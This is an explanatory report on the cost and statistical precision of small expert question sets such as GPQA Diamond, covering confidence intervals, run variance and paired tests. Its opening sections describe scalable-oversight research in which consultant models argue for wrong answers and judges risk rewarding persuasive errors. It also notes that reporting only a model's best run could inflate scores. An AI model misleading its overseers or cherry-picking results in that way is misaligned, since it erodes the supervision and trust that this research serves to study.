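# Small expert-validated question sets and what they can show statistically

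## Why the best-checked expert question sets have only a few hundred questions

An expert question set contains questions that specialists write and check, aiming for ones that other specialists in the field can answer and people outside it cannot. AI developers use these sets to measure what their systems know. Researchers who study AI supervision use them to test whether people can reach answers they don't already know with help from a system that may be wrong or misleading. The best-known example is GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice set in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2024. Its most strictly filtered part, GPQA Diamond, is widely used but has only 198 questions, mainly because each question that passes the filter takes so much skilled labour.

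### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems accurately when they know or can do more than the supervisor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. Developers already train models on human judgments of their answers. If the people judging cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, training will reinforce both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this problem by testing whether a weaker judge gives better reward labels when a critic argues about the stronger model's answer.

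Most proposed remedies are oversight protocols, fixed procedures in which a weaker judge uses stronger systems to answer a question. The judge is the person or model whose final answers the experimenter scores. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. In consultancy, one system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a bad case of training on human feedback. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is close to ordinary chatbot use, where a user usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. The baseline for both protocols is direct answering, in which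 the judge sees the question and the options and answers without help.

Judges' baseline accuracy limits how much improvement a protocol can show. If judges answer 90% of the questions correctly on their own, even a perfect protocol can add only 10 percentage points. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after reading a debate, a gain of 16.3 points. GPT-5.2, one of the model judges, began at about 85%, so it could have gained at most about 15 points. To leave room for improvement, the team wrote the 100 test items by hand, on ten scientific and technological developments that the general public is unlikely to know.

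An experimenter also needs someone who knows the answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement for this called sandwiching, in which the model is better at the task than a less expert group but worse than experts. The less expert group works with the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. Experimenters often simplify this by using an existing answer key instead of experts. The participants are then in the position people may one day be in with more capable systems, except that here someone can check how they did.

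Bowman and colleagues ran a first sandwiching experiment using questions with an answer key, and it shows how hard it is to find suitable questions. They gave participants 100 questions from MMLU, a large collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and another 100 about short stories of some 5,000 words. People who could chat with an AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. But the stories were hard only because participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. And in each group of five participants, one person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results because sandwiching assumes that participants lack the knowledge or skill the questions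 require. That is reasonable, but it is uncomfortable to drop a fifth of the participants after seeing their scores.

Other experiments create the gap by hiding a source text from the judge and showing it to the debaters. Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents, so the gap should ideally come from differences in ability. They included GPQA among their nine tasks. A question provides this kind of gap if specialists can answer it and a clever outsider with a search engine cannot. The main expense is checking both conditions for every question.

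### One question's path through GPQA

An expert with advanced training in the field writes each GPQA question, giving four options and marking one as correct. A second expert in the same field tries to answer the question and comments on it, and the writer may revise it. A third expert then answers the revised version. Next, three skilled non-experts, who have advanced training in a different science, try to answer it with unrestricted access to the web. The experts and non-experts who answer a question to test it are its validators.

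One physics question shows what these stages can and cannot catch. It asked for the correct Kraus operators, which are matrices that describe how noise changes a quantum system. The first expert validator admitted a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer, and noted that a solver could have found it by ruling out options that fail certain conditions. The second expert noticed that the question wrongly attributed Kraus operators to a quantum state, when only a process acting on a state has them. GPQA allowed only one revision, after the first expert's comments, so the error stayed in. Both experts had still tested whether a trained person would settle on the writer's answer, which is what the filter relies on.

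Each question received two expert attempts and three non-expert attempts, and the GPQA team sorted the questions into nested sets by the pattern of right and wrong answers. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes as 546 questions in GPQA Extended, 448 in GPQA Main and 198 in GPQA Diamond. Extended is the collection before this filtering. Researchers who want more questions can use Extended or Main, but the checks on those sets are weaker.

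Diamond is a validated subset, which in this report means the questions that a set's makers kept because the validators' answers fit a required pattern.

Zhong and colleagues summarise the rule for Diamond as keeping a question if both experts answered correctly and the non-experts failed despite unrestricted access to the web. Failure means that most of the three non-experts answered wrongly. The team also accepted a question if one expert was right and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. In about a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question's writer, the expert's own comments described such a mistake.

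Of the 546 questions, 198 (36%) passed. Rough arithmetic explains why so few did. Across the full set, experts chose the writer's answer about 65% of the time. If two experts each had an independent 65% chance, both would be right on 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, of the questions. The non-expert condition then removes some good questions by chance. With four options, at least two of three people guessing blindly will be right 16% of the time, so even a question that no outsider can work out has only an 84% chance of passing this condition. Multiplying 42% by 84% gives about 36%. The close match is partly luck, since two experts' answers to the same question are not independent and the non-experts did somewhat better than guessing. But the estimate shows that pass rates multiply, so a few sensible conditions can together remove most of the questions.

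### What one surviving question costs

The cost of a question that passes the filter follows from the hours spent on every question, including those that fail:

cost per kept question = *r* × (*w* + 2*e* + 3*n*) ÷ *s*

Here *r* is the hourly rate, *w* the hours for writing, *e* the hours for one expert attempt, *n* the hours for one non-expert attempt, and *s* the share of questions that survive. The 2 and 3 are GPQA's numbers of expert and non-expert validators.

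GPQA's experts earned about $100 an hour, the rate *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses to price expert work on Diamond questions. A simplified estimate allows 30 minutes to write each question, 15 minutes for each of two expert attempts and 20 minutes for each of three non-expert attempts. At $100 an hour, those two hours cost $200 per question, or about $109,000 for 546 questions. This is close to the project's actual cost of about $120,000, which excludes the lead researcher's salary. The actual cost works out to about $606 for each of the 198 questions in Diamond.

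By the same formula, a team that wanted 1,000 questions of Diamond quality would have to write nearly 2,760 questions and collect about 13,800 validation attempts, at a survival rate of 36%.

| Assumption about working time | Hours per question written | Cost per question kept | Cost of 1,000 kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified schedule above | 2.0 | $552 | $550,000 |
| GPQA's actual total bill | about 2.2 | $606 | $610,000 |
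| Non-experts take 35 minutes each | 2.75 | $758 | $760,000 |
| As above, with two hours for writing and one for each expert attempt | 5.75 | $1,586 | $1.6 million |

GPQA's non-experts, encouraged by large bonuses for correct answers, spent an average of about 35 minutes on each question, the time used in the third row. Their attempts take up 64% of the paid time in that row, so showing that outsiders cannot answer a question takes more paid time than writing it and having two experts check it. The last row is a hypothetical case, though not an extreme one for graduate-level science, and would take almost 16,000 hours of skilled work.

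These estimates leave out management and assume that a larger project could find enough people at the same rate of pay. That is doubtful, because people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and little need for extra income. The survival rate could also fall. Search engines now return AI-written answers, so non-experts with free use of the web would probably solve more of the questions than GPQA's non-experts did, unless the organisers barred such help.

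Further human work on a finished set is expensive too. *Cost-of-Pass* estimates that it costs $58 to have an expert answer one Diamond question, based on 35 minutes at $100 an hour. The 35 minutes comes from the non-experts, so the figure is only a rough guide for experts. At that price, one new human answer to each of the 198 questions would cost about $11,500.

### Other expensive sets

Question sets that depend on specialists are often small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe that benchmarks with very high-quality labels often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task because they cost much more to build. One of their examples is CUAD, a set of 510 commercial contracts in which annotators marked the clauses that a lawyer would want to review. They give an estimated cost of around $2 million for it.

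*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) estimates the value of its labelling work from 9,283 pages, at least four reviews of each page, five to ten minutes per review, and a rate of $500 an hour. Those inputs give between $1.5 million and $3.1 million. But $500 is the low end of what large American law firms charge their clients, and law students did the labelling, with experienced lawyers checking it, so the project probably paid far less. The labelling still took a lot of work. Each student trained for 70 to 100 hours before starting, and the 510 contracts yielded 13,101 labelled clauses.

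FrontierMath, a set of original research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, was written with more than 60 mathematicians and had about 300 problems when Bowyer and colleagues described it. *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, an Epoch AI job advert for what appears to be this project, offered $300 to $1,000 per question, which comes to $90,000 to $300,000 in writers' fees for 300 problems. The cost of checking is harder to estimate because a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve. If one solution takes five hours at GPQA's rate, two independent expert attempts at each of 300 problems would cost another $300,000.

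Even careful vetting missed many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338. Checking can therefore continue long after a set's release and reduce its size.

Organisers have cut costs, usually by asking less of each checker or by paying less. For *ExpertQA* (2023), 484 people with formal education and at least three years' work in their fields earned $15 an hour plus bonuses. Each question-answer pair in the second stage took 13.8 minutes on average, so the base pay was about $3.50 a pair. Human evaluators for LitQA2, a set of 248 questions about the scientific literature, earned $3 to $6 per question plus a performance bonus. But *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of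 scientific knowledge* (2024) reports only 266 human answers to those questions, barely more than one each, compared with five per question for GPQA. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, recruited contributors through prizes, which was still expensive. *EternalMath* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 contributors and a prize pool of $500,000.

Mathematics sets can also save work by having a computer check some answers. FrontierMath asks for exact answers that a program can compare with the key. HorizonMath, with 101 problems, and FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 50, pose unsolved problems whose solutions a program can verify, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which gives these sizes, notes that such verifiers cannot test most of research mathematics. The verifiers also take skilled labour to build, and Epoch AI names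 payments to mathematicians as the main cost of its open-problems set. Sets are even smaller when people have to read the solutions. First Proof, a project that asks for full proofs, issues its problems in batches of 10, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) attributes the small batches to the time and resources that human checking takes.

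## How precisely 198 questions measure one score

A model that answers 158 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly scores 79.8%. On a second run it might get 155 or 162. A different set of 198 questions from the same writers would also have changed the score. Whether variation from the choice of questions counts as error depends on what the score is meant to estimate.

### Two readings of the same score

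Under the fixed-set reading, the score describes only these 198 questions. It estimates the model's average on them over repeated runs, and enough runs can make that estimate as precise as desired. Under the population reading, the 198 questions represent all the questions that similar specialists might have written and the same filter might have kept. Repeated runs then remove only part of the uncertainty, because they add no new questions.

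NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) and calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. It used results from 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

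There is a decent case for the fixed-set reading. The Diamond questions are all the questions that passed, not a random sample from a larger pool. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases a set of formulas on the wider population, but describes that population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Some practical questions also concern only the set itself, such as whether an outside tester can reproduce the score a developer reported. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two more examples: a driving theory test with published questions, and famous open problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem.

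As Wang argues, people usually care about the ability behind a score. Nobody needs a model to answer the 198 Diamond questions, since the answers are already known. A developer who publishes a Diamond score wants readers to conclude that the model is good at graduate-level science.

Claims about oversight need the population reading, because an experimenter who reports that debate makes judges more accurate is interested in other questions, especially those with no answer key. The fixed-set reading is also hard to apply in practice to human judges. As Wang points out, people can't completely forget their previous thoughts, so an experimenter can't ask the same judge the same question twice and treat the answers as independent. Experimenters can average over repeated runs of a model, but to average over human answers they have to recruit more judges.

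Even the population reading extends only to questions from the same kind of writers and the same filter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* distinguishes generalizing to such questions from the larger step of generalizing to the ability itself, across different wordings, task formats and conditions of use. The formulas below don't account for uncertainty in that larger step, so their margins are a minimum for anyone who takes it.

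### Question noise and answer noise

Miller splits the score on question *i* into two parts:

*sᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *εᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the model's average score on that question over many attempts, and *εᵢ* is the luck of one attempt. If the set has *n* independently drawn questions and the model answers each one *K* times, the variance of the overall score is

Var(score) = [Var(*x*) + E(*σ*²) ÷ *K*] ÷ *n*

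The first term, Var(*x*), measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question. It produces question sampling noise, the uncertainty from which questions happen to be in the set. The second term, the variance of *εᵢ* averaged over the questions, produces answer sampling noise, the uncertainty from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Only the second term shrinks as *K* grows.

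The standard error is the square root of this variance, and it gives the typical distance between the measured score and the true value. When each answer is simply right or wrong and the model answers once, the two terms always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. The formula then becomes

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

An evaluator with a single run can therefore compute the total without knowing the split, but the split matters when there are more runs. For example, two models might both score 80%, one by always getting the same four-fifths of the questions right and the other by having an 80% chance on every question. After one run on 198 questions, both have a standard error of 2.8 points. After 100 runs, the first model's standard error is still 2.8 points, while the second's has fallen to 0.28.

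Real models fall somewhere between. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so that Var(*x*) is 1/12 and the answer term is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but further answers can never bring the reduction above two-thirds. With 198 questions, the 95% margin in this example would be 7.0 points with one answer per question and 4.9 with four, and it could never fall below 4.0.

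Miller warns against two shortcuts. The first is pooling all the answers as if they were independent. Ten runs on Diamond give 1,980 graded answers, and at 80% accuracy the pooled formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points, when the true figure could be as high as 2.8. The second is lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to stop its answers from varying. Suppose a model's chance of success on true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either right every time or wrong every time. This removes the answer noise but raises Var(*x*) from 1/12 to 1/4. The uncertainty of one run is the same as before, and rerunning the model no longer reduces it.

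### The margin at different scores

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The margins for one run on 198 questions are as follows.

| Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Margin in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | ±7.0 | about 14 |
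| 65% | 3.4 | ±6.6 | about 13 |
| 80% | 2.8 | ±5.6 | about 11 |
| 90% | 2.1 | ±4.2 | about 8 |
| 95% | 1.5 | ±3.0 | about 6 |

Each question is worth 0.51 percentage points. The margin of error is widest in the middle of the scale, where scores in oversight experiments tend to fall. If judges answer each of the 198 questions once and get 60% right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

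The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Diamond would need 594 more, which would cost about $360,000 at the $606 spent on each existing question.

### Four ways to compute the interval

The table uses the normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. This method calculates the standard error from the observed score, which makes the interval unreliable near 0% and 100%. A model with a perfect score gets a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. At slightly lower scores, the upper end of the interval can exceed 100%.

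The Wilson interval turns the calculation round. It considers every possible true accuracy and keeps those for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that the candidate accuracy would produce. With *z* = 1.96 this gives

centre = (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

half-width = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)

For 189 correct answers out of 198, *p* is 95.5%. The interval's centre is 94.6% and its half-width is 3.0 points, so it runs from 91.6% to 97.6%. It extends further below the observed score than above it, as it should when the score is this close to 100%.

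The exact interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, replaces the bell curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the true probability of each number of correct answers. It is guaranteed to cover the true value at least 95% of the time, but this makes it wider.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test. A uniform prior treats all accuracies as equally plausible. After *c* correct and *w* wrong answers, it becomes the distribution Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *w*), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies inside the interval, which is how people often wrongly interpret confidence intervals.

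| Method | 189 of 198 correct | 198 of 198 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.6% to 98.4% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 91.6% to 97.6% | 98.1% to 100% |
| Exact | 91.5% to 97.9% | 98.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 91.6% to 97.6% | 98.2% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 sets. They repeated the experiment five times and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy.

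With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals missed the true score 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the observed answers to imitate new data, also missed too often. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for a single score and consider the exact interval needlessly wide in practice.

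Wang treats the normal method as adequate above 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but they see no reason to risk it, because the better methods are just as easy to use, perform no worse on large sets and do much better on small ones. They don't name a threshold for "large enough" because it varies with the situation and is hard to know in advance.

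For Diamond, the choice between the normal and Wilson intervals matters more when scores are near 100%. At 50%, the two intervals differ by only about 0.1 points at each end. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, a direct binomial calculation shows that the normal interval contains the true value in 92.3% of repetitions and the Wilson interval in 94.9%. Most of the normal interval's failures overstate the model's accuracy. If the model misses only five questions, it scores 97.5%, and its normal interval runs from 95.3% to 99.7%, entirely above the true value. The chance of missing five or fewer is 6.6%, which accounts for most of the normal interval's 7.7% failure rate. Wilson is the better default for Diamond because many recent models score above 90%.

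### How much scores vary between runs

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran each of four open models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series 64 times on Diamond and listed every result in *Evaluation is All You Need*.

| Model size (parameters) | Lowest run | Highest run | Average of 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 34.3% | 48.0% | 40.3% |
| 7 billion | 47.0% | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| 14 billion | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.3% |
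| 32 billion | 61.1% | 75.8% | 67.4% |

The largest model's scores span almost 15 points across runs that differ only in the random sampling of its answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's best run beat the 32-billion-parameter model's worst, although their averages are nearly 13 points apart. A developer who reported only the best of many runs could make a model look much stronger than it is.

The extremes of 64 runs exaggerate the usual variation. For the 32-billion model, 60 of the 64 runs scored between 63.6% and 70.7%, and the standard deviation was about 2.3 points. Because every run used the same questions, this variation comes only from answer sampling. Subtracting it from the total variance gives a rough estimate of the noise from the choice of questions. At 67.4% accuracy, the formula gives a total standard error of 3.3 points for one run, or a variance of 11.1 squared points. Answer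 sampling accounts for 5.1 of that. The remaining 6.0, slightly more than half, comes from the choice of questions and corresponds to a standard error of about 2.5 points. Unlimited reruns would therefore reduce the 95% margin only from 6.5 points to 4.8.

Far fewer runs are enough if the score is meant to describe only this fixed set of questions. Zhu and colleagues calculate that estimating a model's average on Diamond to within one point, with 90% confidence, takes 14 runs for each of the two larger models and 26 and 28 for the smaller ones. When they repeated all 64 runs, the averages changed by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

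When an evaluator can do only a few runs, estimates of answer noise are much more reliable if they use the results on individual questions rather than the spread of the total scores. In a simulation of five runs on 100 questions, Wang found that an estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual questions.

Some differences between evaluations are not due to chance, and no interval accounts for them. In the runs above, Zhu and colleagues always listed the correct answer first. Changing the order of the option letters shifted the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 7.3 points, and moving the correct answer to another position shifted it by 6.1. Averaging more runs with the same layout does not remove this bias, but shuffling the options on every run at least turns it into noise that averaging can reduce.

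Stronger models may vary less, since a model that scores 95% can have at most about 1.5 points of answer noise per run. But even on easy questions they are not fully consistent. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time, in which the best model scored 92.4%.

A comparison of two scores from the same fixed set of questions should leave out question noise, but it is easy to include it by mistake. Epoch AI checked whether developers inflate their Diamond scores by comparing the reported scores of eight models with its own runs on the same 198 questions, and found no significant differences. For DeepSeek R1, which scored 71.7% in Epoch AI's runs, the test used a standard error of 3.2 points, exactly what the full formula gives with question noise included. An inflated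 score would have had to exceed Epoch AI's by about 6.3 points to be significant. The test also ignored the answer noise in the developers' own runs, which on its own would make the standard error too small. The reported and measured scores were mostly within two points of each other, so there is little sign of inflation, but the test could have missed a moderate amount.

### Leaderboard scores near 95%

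The best models now answer nearly all of Diamond correctly. On September 1, 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, an independent testing company, had 138 entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%, Grok 4.6 with 94.70% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 94.44%. Vals AI uses two prompts, one with worked examples and one without, and the scores are consistent with 378, 377, 375 and 374 correct answers out of 396, which puts first and second place one answer apart.

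The leader's score equals 189 correct out of 198, the case worked out above, with a Wilson interval of 91.6% to 97.6%. (Using 396 in the formula would give a narrower interval, but it would count every question twice.) Twenty other models on the leaderboard have scores inside the 198-question interval. Some of them may be weaker than the leader, but the ranking alone can't show this. Comparing the models' answers question by question is a more sensitive test.

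The gaps at the top are too small to support the ranking even on the fixed-set reading, which treats it only as a record of which model did best on these particular questions. If answer noise makes up the same share of the variance as it did for the 32-billion-parameter model, it alone gives the leader's score a standard error of about 0.7 points, even after two passes through the questions. That is nearly three graded answers, and the top four models are only four answers apart.

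Results from a second tester support this. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranked GPT-6 Astra first in late November 2026, with 96.3% at one effort setting and 96.1% at another, a difference of less than half a question. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% there, 0.9 points more than on the Vals AI leaderboard. That difference between testers is almost as large as the gap between first and fourth place at Vals AI.

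Vals AI no longer runs Diamond on new models because scores have saturated, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among legacy evaluations. A model that scores 95.45% has missed only nine of the 198 questions, and some of those may have faulty answer keys.

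## How large a difference between two systems must be to show

Suppose two systems each answer the 198 Diamond questions once. The first gets 120 right (60.6%) and the second 110 (55.6%), a gap of 10 questions or 5.1 percentage points. Whether chance could easily produce that gap depends on the number of discordant questions, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Leaderboards rarely publish this number. In this example there are 30 discordant questions, of which the first system gets 20 right and the second gets 10.

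| | Second system right | Second system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system right | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| First system wrong | 10 | 68 | 78 |
| Total | 110 | 88 | 198 |

### The standard error of a difference

If the two systems had answered separate sets of 198 questions, the errors in their scores would be independent and the variances would add up. The unpaired standard error of the difference is then

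SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The two scores have standard errors of 3.47 and 3.53 points, which combine to 4.95 for the difference. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 9.7 points, so the interval runs from −4.7 to +14.8. On this calculation, the second system could easily be the better one.

But both systems answered the same questions. A set that happens to contain many easy questions raises both scores and leaves the gap roughly where it was. The algebra is short. Write each system's average score on question *i* as its overall average *μ*, plus a shared part *hᵢ* for how easy the question is, plus a part *uᵢ* for that system's own strengths and weaknesses:

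*x*_A,i = *μ*_A + *hᵢ* + *u*_A,i

*x*_B,i = *μ*_B + *hᵢ* + *u*_B,i

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *hᵢ*. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by computing the difference on every question first, and then the standard error of those differences. Miller shows that the result can also come from the two separate standard errors and the correlation *r* between the systems' scores on individual questions:

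paired SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

Comparing two systems on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both. Random variation in their answers does not cancel, because it is independent between the systems.

When every answer is right or wrong, the difference on a question is +1, −1 or 0. With *b* discordant questions favouring the first system and *c* favouring the second, the formula becomes

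paired SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

For 20 and 10 discordant questions out of 198, this gives a standard error of 2.74 points and a margin of 5.4 points. The interval now runs from −0.3 to +10.4 points and just includes zero. The correlation is 0.69, and pairing removes 69% of the variance. An unpaired comparison would need about 646 questions for each system to be as precise.

The same 10-question gap can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the systems disagree:

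| Discordant questions (first : second) | Paired 95% margin (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | ±3.1 | 0.002 |
| 15 : 5 | ±4.4 | 0.04 |
| 20 : 10 | ±5.4 | 0.10 |
| 30 : 20 | ±7.0 | 0.20 |
| 53 : 43 | ±9.7 | 0.36 |

The last row is close to what two systems with these scores would produce if their successes were unrelated, and there pairing gains nothing.

A reader with only two published scores can't count discordant questions. For that case, Wang compared many pairs of language models and offers a rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one score. In Wang's online results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the paired standard error is 1.9 points and the ordinary one is 2.2. In the worked example, the rule would give a margin of 6.8 points, somewhat wider than the true 5.4. The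 rule works less well for weak models on multiple-choice questions, because when scores are close to what guessing would produce, the standard error of the difference is nearer to the unpaired figure.

### McNemar's test

The p-values in the table come from the exact version of McNemar's test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. The test excludes the 168 questions on which the systems agree, because those don't favour either one. If the systems are equally good, each of the other 30 questions is like a fair coin toss. Thirty tosses split 20 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction, 9.9% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

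A single question could have changed that result. If one of the second system's 10 wins had gone to the first, the split would have been 21 to 9 and the p-value 0.04. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which used the exact test to compare models on medical exam questions, warns that a significant result can depend on a handful of questions when few are discordant.

When two systems each run once on 198 questions, no gap smaller than six questions, or 3.0 points, can be significant at the 5% level. Even if every discordant question favours the same system, five such questions give a p-value of 0.06, while six give 0.03. The first and fourth models on the Vals AI leaderboard were four graded answers apart over two passes through the questions. Even if they had disagreed on only those four answers, and the four were independent, the p-value would be 0.125.

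Many programs use an approximate version of the test, which compares (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) with a chi-squared distribution. For the worked example, it gives a p-value of 0.07, while the exact test gives 0.10. The exact test is a little cautious. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated 500-question comparisons that should have detected a difference 80% of the time. The approximate test typically detected it in 79% of trials and the exact test in 76%. The choice can matter even on large sets. Two open models that scored 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049 by one version and 0.054 by the other.

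Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian analysis for small paired comparisons. In their simulations with few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals contained the true difference far too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the pairing, because it can give narrower intervals, but consider an unpaired Bayesian method a reasonable and simpler alternative. The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one system is better, which a p-value doesn't. For the worked example, a simple version that treats every possible split of the discordant questions as equally plausible beforehand gives a probability of about 96% that the first system is better. Someone who expected the two to be nearly equal would get a lower probability. Still, someone choosing between them today, at equal cost, should choose the first.

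### Overlapping error bars

Two scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, so readers who judge a comparison by overlap, as they often do, will dismiss many real differences. In the example, the two systems' 95% intervals overlap a great deal, running from 53.8% to 67.4% for the first and from 48.6% to 62.5% for the second. Intervals this wide stop overlapping only when the scores are 13.7 points apart, but the unpaired comparison needs a gap of only 9.7 points and the paired one, at this rate of disagreement, 5.4.

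*CADEngBench* (2026), a test of computer-aided design skills, notes that confidence intervals for single scores "do not directly test whether two models differ". A small set can support some comparisons that its error bars seem to rule out. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7%) did not differ significantly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash (40.0%) was clearly ahead of three models that scored 32% to 34%.

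### Power and the minimum detectable difference

The calculations so far start from a result, but an experimenter who is still planning needs to know how likely the test is to detect a real difference. That probability is the test's power, and it depends on the size of the difference. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

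The true gap between two systems must be larger than the margin of error to show reliably. An observed gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the observed gap would fall short of it half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. In the worked example, that is 7.7 points, or about 15 questions. A true gap of 5.1 points would give a significant result in only about 45% of repetitions. Reaching 80% power for that gap would take about 458 questions if the two systems disagreed at the same rate, and the extra 260 would cost almost $158,000 at GPQA's $606 per surviving question.

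Low power also inflates the gaps that do come out significant. If the true gap is 3 points, the test detects it about 19% of the time, and only when chance raises the observed gap to 5.4 points or more, nearly twice its true size.

Miller gives a formula that includes repeated runs:

*δ* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β) × √[(*ω*² + *σ*_A² ÷ *K*_A + *σ*_B² ÷ *K*_B) ÷ *n*]

Here *δ* is the minimum detectable difference. The first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84 for a 5% significance level and 80% power. *ω*² measures how much the gap between the two models' average scores varies from question to question. *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² measure the noise in each model's answers, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the number of runs for each model.

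Miller's example has 198 questions, the size of Diamond. He sets *ω*² to 1/9 and each model's answer noise to 1/6, and finds that ten runs per question instead of one lower the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Conventional rounding gives 13.3 and 7.6.) By the same formula, two runs give 10.5 points and four give 8.8. With unlimited runs the noise terms vanish and the formula becomes

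2.80 × √((1/9) ÷ 198) = 6.6 points

The first ten runs give most of the improvement that repeated runs can provide. Detecting a difference smaller than 6.6 points requires more questions, or a pair of models whose scores differ by a more consistent amount from question to question.

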